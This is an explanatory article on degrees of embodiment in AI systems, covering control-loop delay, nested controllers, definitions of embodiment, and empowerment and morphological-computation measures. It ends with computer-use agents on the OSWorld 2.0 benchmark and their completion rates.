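# Degrees of embodiment in AI systems: sensing and acting in software, robots, wearables and neural interfaces

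## How a closed loop of sensing and acting works

Embodied artificial intelligence is the study and construction of AI systems that sense their surroundings, act on them and respond to the results. Household robots are the familiar example, but driverless cars, powered leg braces and automatic insulin pumps also fit this definition. A program that operates a computer fits too if "surroundings" is read loosely, though Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, don't consider agents embodied if they exist only on the web and have no visible form.

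All of these systems work in a closed loop, in which the results of each action reach the system's sensors and influence its next action. Control engineers developed the theory of such loops while working on boilers and aircraft, and most of it still applies when a large neural network chooses the actions.

### Once round the loop

A room thermostat and its boiler have every part of a closed loop. The state is the room's temperature. A sensor turns that state into a reading, say 18 °C. The policy, the rule that maps what a system senses to what it does, compares the reading with the 20 °C that the householder chose and selects "heat on". The thermostat then sends the boiler a command as an electrical signal. The boiler is the actuator, the part that turns a command into a physical effect. It warms the room, the state changes, the sensor takes a new reading and the policy runs again. If someone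 opens a window, the temperature falls and the heating comes back on, although the thermostat has no information about windows.

A boiler on a timer has the same actuator but gets no feedback about the room's temperature. It runs from six until eight however cold or hot the room is. Engineers call this an open loop, meaning that the system follows a fixed plan without using the results to correct it. Open loops are cheap to build and work well enough in predictable conditions, but they cannot correct for disturbances or their own errors.

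Larger systems add stages between the sensor and the command. *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* (Aghaee and Shaker, 2026) describes a cycle of sensing, estimation, planning, control and actuation. Real sensor readings are noisy and incomplete, so the system has to estimate the underlying state from them before it plans.

A well-designed body can make some corrections without sensing. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, describe a walking machine with no motors, sensors or processor that walks down a slope using gravity and the swing of its legs. They also describe a simulated one-legged hopper with a fixed motor rhythm. When it meets a step in the ground, it stumbles, and its springy leg alone brings it back to a steady gait. Such machines work only in a narrow range of conditions (the walker needs a slope of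 the right angle), and Hoffmann and Pfeifer regard control as indispensable for anything more versatile.

### What tools add to a chatbot

A chatbot that answers one question has almost no loop, because the exchange ends once it has generated a reply. If a user asks why a printer has gone offline, the answer is an open-loop plan, since the chatbot receives no signal if the advice fails. When the user writes "that didn't work", the loop closes, but the user does both the sensing and the acting, so it runs only as fast as the user can walk to the printer and type.

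If the same model has tools, meaning programs it can call by writing a command, it can query the printer's status, read the reply, restart the print service and query the status again. The second query matters as much as the restart, because a model that sends commands without checking their effects has an actuator but still runs open loop.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, also want agents to learn from the world's reaction, and they object that language models get their knowledge from training on a fixed body of data. Their objection concerns the loop over learning, whereas the printer example concerns the loop over actions. A model with tools can close the loop over actions by correcting its next action within a task, but the loop over learning stays open because its trained parameters don't change.

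### Delay, rate and channels

Loop delay is the time from an event in the world to the system's first action that takes account of it. In that time, a moving object travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. A ball rolling at 1 m/s moves 2 cm during a 20 ms cycle, and a gripper can allow for that by opening a little wider than the ball. If the cycle includes a call to a large model that takes 5 s, the ball moves 5 m, so the model's answer may accurately describe a position the ball has already left.

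*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of much shorter delays on vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take images, an instruction and often the robot's own state and produce movement commands. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to set a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s. The arm succeeded in 71.5% of attempts with no computing delay and in 40.5% with a delay of 100 ms. The tolerance explains much of the drop, because the bowl has to land within a 3 cm zone around the plate's centre and the plate moves 2 cm during 200 ms of extra delay. Delay had less effect when the arm had to lift a bowl off a moving cabinet, where success fell from 86.5% to 74.0% at 100 ms. For targets that hardly moved, even 200 ms changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. The models had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, so delay might affect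 models trained on moving objects less.

Control rate is the number of new commands a controller issues per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A high control rate does not guarantee a short delay. The arm in these trials received 20 commands a second, but the model issued them in batches, and the arm carried out five commands from each batch before it used a newer image. Wen and colleagues give the average age of the image behind a command as (H − 1)/2 + L steps, where H is the number of commands carried out per batch and L is the computing delay in steps. With H = 5, the average age is two steps, or 100 ms, even if computing takes no time. With 100 ms of computing, it is 200 ms.

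The computer is often only one source of delay. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a gripper that catches a pen within a 30 cm fall, which takes about a quarter of a second. The camera took about two frames at 30 frames a second, or 67 ms, the model took 27 ms, and the gripper took up to 60 ms to close. They rejected a type of camera common in robotics research because its delay alone exceeded 100 ms. The whole reaction took less than 200 ms, and the gripper caught the pen in all ten trials. They concede that a far simpler network could have learned the task, which is essentially choosing when to close the gripper. The trials are evidence about speed, but they don't test how well a large model would handle a complicated movement at that pace.

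The pen-catcher has one output, open or closed. Engineers call each separate quantity that a system can sense or command a channel. A tendon-driven robotic hand in Hoffmann and Pfeifer's survey can move in 18 independent ways. More channels allow finer action but give a supervisor more to monitor. The count can be misleading, though, because the hand's elastic tendons and soft fingertips let it conform to an object's shape in response to a single "close" command.

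Proprioception is a body's sensing of its own position, movement and forces. It lets a person touch their nose in the dark, and insects use it to coordinate their legs. When one leg pushes the body forward, the joints of every other leg on the ground bend or stretch, and sensors in those joints register the change without any message from a central controller. In machines, proprioception usually updates much faster than vision. Ma and colleagues note that force sensors can deliver over 2,000 samples a second, while their camera delivers 30 images a second.

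### Why fast loops sit inside slow ones

Balancing is harder than catching in one respect: the error feeds on itself. A stick on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans, so a late correction has to be a bigger one. *Virtual stick balancing*, a study of human balance, gives the limit for a simple controller that responds to the stick's angle and to how fast that angle is changing. The shortest stick that it can keep upright is

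L = ¾ g τ²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and τ is the feedback delay. Because the delay is squared, doubling it makes the shortest manageable stick four times as long.

| Loop delay | Distance an object at 1 m/s travels | Shortest stick the controller can balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 2 cm | 3 mm |
| 100 ms | 10 cm | 7 cm |
| 200 ms | 20 cm | 29 cm |
| 5 s | 5 m | 184 m |

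*Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* reports estimates of the human delay in this task from 0.08 to 0.22 s, which put the limit between 5 and 36 cm according to the formula. Prediction can partly compensate for the delay. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* points out that top table-tennis players complete a forehand swing in under 200 ms, while the path from eye to arm takes about 160 ms, so vision can hardly guide the stroke. The nervous system can instead use an efference copy, an internal copy of the motor command, to predict the movement before sensory feedback arrives. It can't predict an unexpected shove, however, so the response to one is still subject to the full delay.

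Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, put the contrast between balancing and planning into a small model. At each time step an existing error multiplies by a factor *a*, and a disturbance of up to one unit adds to it. Let T be the delay minus any advance warning of the disturbance, counted in steps. When T is positive, the delay alone permits a worst-case error of

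1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹

If errors double at each step (a = 2), the error can reach 1 with one step of delay, 31 with five and 1,023 with ten. When the warning is at least as long as the delay, this part of the error disappears, and the rest depends on how finely the controller can express its commands.

A slow loop is fast enough for planning. A robot can take five seconds to decide which room to visit first, provided the answer will still hold five seconds later, but it has to respond to a slipping foot much sooner.

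Designers therefore nest fast loops inside slow ones. Matni and colleagues describe a common pattern with three layers. The decision layer at the top sets goals and runs slowest. The planning layer turns each goal into a path, and the feedback layer at the bottom keeps the machine on that path, with motor controllers that often run faster than 1,000 Hz. The feedback layer has so little time for each calculation that it has to be simple, which is possible because it only has to shrink the gap between the planned position and the actual one.

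The human body divides the work in a similar way. Matni and colleagues discuss experiments with a mountain-biking simulator in which riders used vision to anticipate turns in the trail, while quicker reflexes dealt with the bumps. The nerves involved are suited to these different tasks. The optic nerve has about a million thin, slow fibres, which are suited to carrying detail. The nerve from the balance organs has only about 20,000 fibres, but they are much faster and, on average, more than four times as thick.

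Robot builders have copied this arrangement. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a system for whole-body movement that updates its interpretation of the scene 1 to 3 times a second and its actions 25 to 30 times a second. The faster part keeps using the last interpretation until a new one arrives. This keeps the movement smooth, but the robot can also keep carrying out an outdated plan precisely.

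A language model's timing and reliability largely determine where it belongs in such a stack. Aghaee and Shaker find that it is most credible in the upper layers, where it can interpret, plan and talk to operators. They rate direct control of the actuators as the least mature and riskiest use. Such control needs predictable timing and formal guarantees, which language models do not offer. The faster VLAs fit this division a little less neatly. Ma and colleagues sketch a single model with a force loop at 480 Hz, a visual loop at 30 Hz and a text loop below 1 Hz, but they have not built the complete system.

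### Six facts about any loop

Six facts are enough to compare a thermostat with a humanoid robot or a brain implant: what the system senses, what it can change, its loop delay and rate, how many channels it has, whether an error can be undone, and who can interrupt it and how fast. The table lists them for three systems from the preceding pages.

| | Room thermostat | Language model with tools that edit files | Pen-catching gripper |
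|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Air temperature | File contents and the output of its commands | The pen, through one camera |
| Can change | Heating | Files, and whatever else its permissions reach | The position of one gripper |
| Delay and rate | Minutes for the room to respond | Typically seconds per step | Under 200 ms, with 30 images a second |
| Channels | One in, one out | Text both ways, through any number of commands | One camera in, one open-or-close command out |
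| Can an error be undone? | Yes, the room cools again | Often, if a backup exists | No, a missed pen hits the floor |
| Who can interrupt, and how fast? | Anyone in the house, in good time | The user, between steps | Nobody during the fall |

The last two rows depend on each other. A late interruption matters little if errors are easy to undo, but if they are permanent, the interruption has to come before the action takes effect. Two arrangements for human supervision differ in when a person can interrupt. A human in the loop approves each action before the system carries it out, while a human on the loop watches the system act and may intervene.

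Approval adds the person's reading and thinking time to the loop delay. This is tolerable when a model is about to delete a folder, but impossible for a motor controller that issues a thousand commands a second. Watching doesn't slow the loop, but the supervisor's reaction time limits how quickly they can intervene. With a delay of 160 ms from eye to arm, a robot arm moving at 1 m/s covers 16 cm before the supervisor's hand starts towards the stop button, even if they were looking at the right spot and had no doubt about what they saw. In a nested system, one person can approve the plan at the slow layer and then watch while the fast layers carry it out. If harm develops faster than a person can react, the machine's own safety system has to trigger the stop.

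## Definitions and measures of embodiment

A thermostat, a language model with file-editing tools and a pen-catching gripper all have closed loops, but researchers disagree about which of them are embodied. The broadest definition in use includes rocks, while the narrowest excludes every machine that existed when it was proposed. Some researchers have tried to measure embodiment numerically instead of classifying systems as embodied or not.

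### Embodiment as mutual disturbance

The broadest definition comes from *On Bots and Bacteria* (Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 1999), a short conference paper about software modelled on bacteria. Under this definition, a system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can disturb X's state and some of X's possible states can disturb E's. The definition draws on structural coupling, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a relation in which a system and its environment can each change the other's state.

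Under Quick and colleagues' definition, physical features count only if they affect how a system and its environment can disturb each other, so a program can be embodied in a file system or on the web. They wanted a definition that roboticists and software builders could share, and used the bacterium *E. coli* as their model. Its receptors can't detect the direction of food, and it can only swim smoothly ("run") or turn to face a random direction ("tumble"). Nutrients make running more likely, which is enough to guide it towards food.

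Their program, Phenomorph, applied the same scheme to web pages. The user chose keywords to serve as nutrients. A page containing them stimulated a row of simple on/off cells in the program, and the more active these cells were, the more likely the program was to "run" rather than "tumble". It did both by following links. Phenomorph responded in varied ways to different pages but could not yet home in on information. It also had little effect on its environment, since following a link determines which page comes next but hardly changes the web.

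Quick and colleagues point out that coupling only makes interaction possible and that the amount of interaction varies enormously, so embodiment should come in degrees. They suggest measuring it by the total complexity of the relationship between system and environment over all possible interactions, which might depend partly on the bandwidth of the channels. They cite two existing mathematical treatments of complexity that could be used, but they don't compute a value for the bacterium, Phenomorph or any other system.

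The standard objection to the definition is that it counts a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra as embodied, because the wind constantly disturbs the rock and the rock disturbs the flow of air. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, credits the example to Quick and colleagues themselves, and also quotes Alexander Riegler's complaint that every system is coupled to its environment in one sense or another. The objection seems decisive against the definition as a yes-or-no test, because everything would pass. It does less damage to the idea of degrees, since a rock could score close to zero, but that reply needs an actual measure, which Quick and colleagues only proposed.

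### Ziemke's six notions

Ziemke asked what kind of body embodied cognition is supposed to need, and he found six different answers in the literature.

| Notion | What it requires | What it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | System and environment can each disturb the other | Robots, software agents, granite |
| Historical | The system's present form results from past interaction with its environment | Living things, and programs that organised themselves instead of following an explicit design |
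| Physical | A physical body | Robots, chairs, granite, but no software |
| Organismoid | A body with a form or senses like an organism's | Animals, humanoid robots, a wheeled robot with cricket-like ears |
| Organismic | A living body that produces and maintains itself | Living things, but no machine as of 2003 |
| Social | Postures, gestures and expressions that play a part in social interaction | People; Ziemke leaves machines as an open question |

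An organismoid body may resemble a living organism only very slightly. The robot with cricket-like ears ran on wheels, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears. That spacing reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to particular sound frequencies.

Ziemke considered a stricter version of the physical notion, which would require sensors and motors and so exclude chairs. He did not list it separately because he found it hard to say exactly how sensors and motors differ from other channels through which a system and the world disturb each other. The organismic notion avoids this problem by limiting embodiment to living things. A living cell continually produces its own components, whereas people build a robot from parts and give it its rules. Ziemke cautioned that this notion comes close to equating cognition with life, and so does not explain what is special about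 the cognition of humans and other higher animals.

The six notions don't form a strict hierarchy. In *Embodiment and Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues (2021) revised the list and called their version "only loosely hierarchical". They added virtual embodiment, meaning a simulated body in a simulated environment, and dropped the social notion because it concerns what a body is used for. On their account, a simulated character can have a long history of interaction with its world that a physical robot may lack.

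Guckelsberger and colleagues also illustrate how loosely researchers use the word "embodiment". They searched the proceedings of one annual conference on computational creativity from 2010 to 2020 and found 99 papers that used it or a related word. In 51 of these, the use was only metaphorical. Most of the 36 papers they finally analysed gave no explicit definition, so the team usually had to infer the type of embodiment from the system's description.

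### What current definitions are for

The disagreement has continued in the era of language models. Fung and colleagues at Meta divide embodied AI agents into three classes. Virtual agents have a visible form, such as an avatar or a game character. Wearable agents run on devices such as camera glasses, which capture the scene from the wearer's viewpoint. Robotic agents operate a machine in the physical world. A web agent with no visible form falls outside all three. Fung and colleagues also hold that robots and drones lack the autonomy of true AI agents if a person steers them remotely or they only follow pre-programmed instructions.

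Fung and colleagues' classification makes more sense in light of the purposes they give for embodiment than as a measure of what a system can change. It includes an avatar that only talks but excludes an invisible agent that can delete a company's files. It also includes smart glasses, which they describe as "embodied by the user" because the wearer does most of the acting. One purpose they give is interaction with the physical world, which for them includes simple awareness of the surroundings. Another is better interaction with people, and they cite studies in which users trusted embodied agents more. An avatar's face may matter a good deal for that trust, while an agent's permission to edit files probably doesn't.

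*Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach* (Mossbridge, 2024) instead defines an embodied system as one with continuous access to information about its own hardware and software, such as its battery level or processor use. The system doesn't need to be able to act, and Mossbridge compares one that only senses to a paralysed human. By this standard, a server program that tracks its own workload could qualify, while an agent that edits files without monitoring itself might not. The definition is part of a checklist of ten design choices for developers. Some of the other items are highly speculative, such as access to "nonlocal" information, so the checklist is better evidence of how much usage varies than of a settled view.

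A third approach comes from research on consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) lists eight indicators for theories that locate consciousness in the interaction between an organism and its environment. One is sensorimotor coupling, in which a system's actions continuously change what it senses and what it senses continuously guides its actions. According to the paper, a language model "has no sensorimotor coupling at all" and robots' coupling is often impoverished.

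That verdict applies to a model that answers a prompt and stops. A model with tools receives the results of its commands, which is enough coupling under Quick and colleagues' definition, but it receives them in separate steps rather than through the continuous channels that the indicator describes. Chandaria and colleagues doubt that even a simulated environment would always be sufficient, because its delays and obstacles are programmed parameters. They treat each indicator as a feature that should raise one's confidence that a system is conscious, if one already accepts this family of theories, but not as a necessary condition.

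Much of the disagreement is therefore about purpose. Quick and colleagues wanted common ground between two fields, and Ziemke wanted to separate different claims about cognition, including the claim that intelligence needs a physical body. Fung and colleagues were describing a research programme intended to lead to products. None of them set out to judge how much harm a system could do or how easily a person could stop it. The broad definition is the safest starting point for that purpose because it doesn't exclude a powerful web agent that lacks a face, but it is only useful with a way to distinguish strong coupling from weak.

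### Empowerment

One candidate is empowerment, which measures how much influence a system could have on what it will later sense. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel that runs from a system's actions, through the world, to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is the later sensor reading. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the actions, so empowerment describes what a system could do, regardless of what it actually does.

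In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the system can reach (*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, 2018). Suppose an agent on a grid senses its position and can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. In an open cell, these five actions lead to five different positions, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves. The usual convention, according to *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), is that an agent that runs into a wall stays where it was. The five actions then lead to only three different positions, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

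The same rule works for sequences of actions. The table assumes a large grid and, for the open cell, no wall within two moves.

| Position | Cells reachable in one step | Empowerment | Cells reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The researcher chooses the number of steps, and this choice can change how positions compare as well as their empowerment values. On a board of 5 by 5 cells, eight steps are enough to reach all 25 cells from anywhere, so the corner and the centre both have an empowerment of log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits, as does every other position.

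Empowerment depends on sensing as much as acting. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) stresses that influence counts only if the agent can observe it. If the agent in the open cell could sense its row but not its column, it could distinguish only three outcomes, and its empowerment would fall from 2.32 to 1.58 bits. With no sensor, it would have zero empowerment, however freely it moved. It would also have zero empowerment on a floor so slippery that every command sent it to a random cell, because its choice of command would make no difference to where it ended up.

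Empowerment also handles the granite outcrop, which scores log₂ 1 = 0 because a rock has no alternative actions to choose between. But someone still has to decide what counts as an action and what counts as a sensor, a distinction Ziemke found hard to draw.

Robots add another complication because their positions and forces vary continuously. A perfect sensor could distinguish infinitely many positions, and the empowerment of a robot that had one would be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps the value finite by adding noise to the sensor and limiting the power of the actions. For a single channel with the usual bell-shaped noise, the capacity is

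½ log₂(1 + P/N)

where P is the power of the signal that the actions produce at the sensor and N is the power of the noise. If P is 15 times N, the capacity is 2 bits. If the researcher assumes a quieter sensor, with P at 255 times N, it is 4 bits. The machine's actions are the same in both cases.

Software raises the opposite problem, because it is often unclear which states are really different. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are different strings but describe the same position. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) therefore trained a network to place equivalent descriptions close together before estimating the information. They tested this method on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the right answer directly. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80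 to 0.94 with the calculated values, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored higher still.

Song and colleagues also applied the method to agents that browse websites or use tools, and they report a strong correlation between empowerment and average task performance. Their measure uses the actions that an agent tends to choose, whereas the channel capacity defined by Salge and colleagues requires a search for the best possible distribution of actions. Two agents with the same browser and permissions can therefore get different scores if one keeps returning to the same pages. The measure suits their aim of judging an agent's capability, but it mixes the agent's skill with its coupling to its environment. Calculating channel capacity exactly is rarely practical anyway,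 because even the grid agent has 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten actions.

### Morphological computation

Empowerment takes no account of how much of the work the body does by itself. Morphological computation is the contribution that a system's body and surroundings make to its behaviour beyond what the controller commands. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2018), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, discuss one way to measure it:

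I(W′; W | A)

W is the present state of the world, including the system's body. W′ is the state a moment later, and A is the command sent to the actuators. The formula gives how much information, in bits, W adds to a prediction of W′ when A is already known. If the command alone determined what happened next, the value would be zero.

Passive walkers, motorless machines that walk down a slope, are the clearest example. The engineer Tad McGeer described the first in 1990, and a later two-legged version has arms that swing opposite to its legs to keep it balanced. These machines receive no commands, so everything predictable about their next step depends on the slope and the current positions and speeds of their limbs.

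A lamp with a push button illustrates a flaw in the measure. Each press turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and someone tosses a coin to decide whether to press. Neither the lamp's present state nor the press alone gives any information about the lamp's next state, but together they determine it. I(W′; W | A) is therefore one bit, and the measure attributes to the lamp information that exists only in the combination of lamp and press.

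Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh therefore split the value into two parts:

I(W′; W | A) = unique information + synergistic information

Unique information is available from the present state of the world but not from the command. Synergistic information is available only from the two together. They propose the unique part as the better measure of morphological computation, and it is zero for the lamp. In simulations that let them adjust the influence of the world and the command separately, the unique part rose and fell as they expected, but the undivided measure stayed positive even when the command had more influence than the world.

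The evidence comes from a model in which the world, the sensor and the command each have only two possible values. The measure is also correlational, so it doesn't establish causation, and it requires a full record of the world's state, which a robot's own sensors can't supply. Another limit, which matters for fast feedback loops, arises when the controller senses the world perfectly and always gives the same command in the same state. In this model, the command and the state then carry identical information, so none can be attributed to the body alone and the measure falls to zero, however much the body contributes.

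Energy use gives a rougher but more practical indication. The mechanical cost of transport is the work done by the actuators divided by the product of the walker's weight and the distance it covers, so it has no units. Hoffmann and Pfeifer report estimates of 1.6 for Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO and 0.05 for a person. Two powered robots based on passive walkers came close to the human figure, at 0.055 for one built at Cornell and 0.08 for one built at Delft. Both robots sensed only contact with the ground and used only on/off commands, sent once per step.

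Clark (2008), in *The Active Body*, compares walkers by the total energy they use, not just the mechanical work, divided by their weight times the distance travelled. The result is about 3.2 for ASIMO and 0.2 for a human. Moving a 50 kg walker 100 m would take roughly 157 kJ at ASIMO's rate and 10 kJ at the human rate. Clark attributes the difference to control. ASIMO used its motors to hold each joint to a precise planned angle, while human legs swing partly like pendulums and need only an occasional push.

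These figures describe robots of the early 2000s. The comparison supports the narrow claim that a suitable body can replace a good deal of control and energy in one particular task. A low cost of transport does not prove that a body is well designed, since motors and gears also affect that cost, and it does not measure general ability. ASIMO, for example, could climb stairs, which a passive walker cannot do.

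### Can one scale cover a web agent, a robot and an implant?

Salge and colleagues claim that empowerment is universal in that a system could change its body completely and still have a comparable value. They also acknowledge that researchers must make several choices when applying it, which can affect the outcome. Three hypothetical systems illustrate how much these choices can matter.

A web agent on a page with 1,000 links, each leading to a page it can recognise, has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The empowerment of a robot arm with seven joints, and a time step long enough to reach any position, depends on its sensors. If they distinguish two positions per joint, the arm has 7 bits and ranks below the web agent. If they distinguish ten, it has about 23 bits and ranks well above. The arm can reach the same objects and hit a bystander just as hard in both cases.

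The third system is an implant that stimulates a nerve at any of 16 strengths. If it can sense 16 distinguishable responses, its empowerment is 4 bits. If it has no sensor, its empowerment is zero, even though the patient feels every pulse. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the system's boundary. If the patient counts as part of the system, its actions include everything the patient can do with their hands and voice, and the score has little to do with the implant.

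An empowerment score of zero is defensible as a measure of how well a device controls what it senses, but it is dangerous to use it as a measure of how much the device can do to somebody. Empowerment does not account for consequences, so a choice between two fonts and a choice between two drug doses can each count as one bit.

Morphological computation is even less suited to ranking different kinds of system. A high score means that the next state depends heavily on the present one and not on the command, which can happen for many reasons. A passive walker would score well because its builders tuned its legs, but a robot falling downstairs with its motors off could score well too. For a web agent, W would include the websites, and most pages stay the same whatever the agent does. For an implant, it would include the patient's nervous system, which is active with or without stimulation. The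 measure makes sense for comparing two leg designs under the same controller, where an engineer could learn something about the legs from a difference in score.

The examples suggest that the problem is trying to measure embodiment with a single number, though someone may find a better formula. Loop delay, the number of channels and the permanence of errors are different properties, and a system can be high on one and low on another. It is better to list them separately in a profile. The six facts used earlier to compare a thermostat, a language model with tools and a gripper already provide most of this profile. The definitions suggest adding whether the system acts by itself or through a person, since smart glasses depend on their wearer for most of what they do.

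A profile still allows some comparisons of degree. One system is more embodied than another if it is at least as strongly coupled to its surroundings in every respect and more strongly in at least one. For example, a gripper becomes more embodied if engineers add a second camera without slowing it or changing anything else. Many pairs of systems cannot be ranked this way. The web agent may have more options than the nerve stimulator, but the stimulator acts faster and directly on a body. Chandaria and colleagues similarly argue that a conscious drone's experience would differ from a humanoid's without being lesser or greater.

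A single score would depend on somebody's decision about how to weigh a short delay against a reversible error, and the formula would make that decision harder to find and dispute. The main argument for using a score instead of a profile is convenience, since a regulator deciding which machines need an emergency stop would find a threshold on one scale much easier to apply than seven entries. A single number is less misleading within one family of machines, where the sensors, the time step and the assumed noise can stay fixed. Empowerment can then show whether a new sensor has extended what a robot can detectably control, and the cost of transport can show whether a new leg saves energy.

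## Software agents: a computer screen and a simulated body

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Most are built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. These agents count as embodied only under the broader definitions of embodiment. Their loop of sensing and acting is slow enough to follow one step at a time.

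### An expense claim, one screenshot at a time

In June 2026, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of 108 long computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must claim back an employee's travel expenses. It gets a short instruction and a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) with the expenses policy already open.

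The model receives a screenshot, reasons in text and issues an action, such as a click at particular coordinates or a line of typing. The virtual machine carries out the action, waits three seconds and returns a new screenshot. The agent looks up account codes in the policy, finds receipts in the employee's email, matches them to bank charges, copies personal details from an earlier report and fills in the form. A new email can arrive during the task and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another language model.

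Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 retained much of the evidence throughout this task, but it got the exact daily allowance and the attachments wrong before submitting the claim. Such errors were common. The agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they lost track of instructions, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and fixing them.

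Some agents can batch several actions into one step. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps, or nearly five per step. Batching raised its rate of fully completed tasks from 18.5% to 20.6%, and Opus 4.7's from 13.9% to 18.2%. Batching is less risky on a desktop than for a robot arm with a moving target, because most windows stay where they are.

### Full completion and partial scores

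Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which test the final state of the computer. The partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit an agent earns. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. Opus 4.8's best run in June had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks, or about 22 of 108.

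Even a fairly reliable agent often fails at long tasks. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, and the chances were independent, it would complete 0.95²⁷, or 25%, of its tasks. Real errors are not independent, because one missed message can spoil several checkpoints, but longer tasks are clearly harder to complete. In the team's analysis of task length, the two strongest models completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

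The online tracker Steel lists newer results. Most come from the models' developers, but Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the benchmark, ran two of the tests below independently of the developers.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, its developer and a co-author of the benchmark |
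| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, its developer, on a subset of tasks that work offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and grading |

The modifications make Fable 5.1's lead hard to interpret, and the gap between Muse Spark 1.3 and Opus 5 is smaller than one task in 108. Still, full completion has clearly risen since June. In the table, Sai earned more partial credit than Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks, so the two scores can rank systems differently. Partial credit is useful to someone who will check and correct the work, but full completion is the relevant score for an expense claim that goes straight to the finance department.

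Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a partial score of 65.7% on the same subset. Some of the evidence about newer models does not concern screen use. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put its November model 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in partial credit on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Only 34% of the test's public tasks use graphical software as their main tool.

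Scores on the older OSWorld test are much higher because its tasks take a person about two minutes. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 had reached 75%, just above the human figure of 72.4%. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. Digitalic also cites Epoch AI's warning that an agent can solve about 15% of the older tasks by typing commands, without using the graphical interface, and can take shortcuts with Python scripts in another 30%. Ellis's *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that agents still fell well short of people on long tasks in a November test covering six platforms, including phones.

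### What the screenshot loop lacks and what it has

The agent works from screenshots, but the screen can change while it decides what to do. In a hotel-booking task, for example, the agent has to close a promotional pop-up that drifts across the screen before continuing. A person can do this easily, but the model finds the close button in the screenshot and clicks where the button no longer is. If the button is 30 pixels wide and moves at 100 pixels a second, a click aimed at its centre will miss after 0.15 s, far less time than a large model takes to reason about an image.

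Only six of the 108 tasks involve this kind of movement, so it explains few of the failures. In ten others, the requirements change while the agent works. A manager may send a chat message that raises a budget or replaces an approved supplier, and the agent has to notice it and revise a purchase order. The agent has plenty of time to react but often continues with its original plan, so a faster model would not necessarily help here, though it would help with the pop-up.

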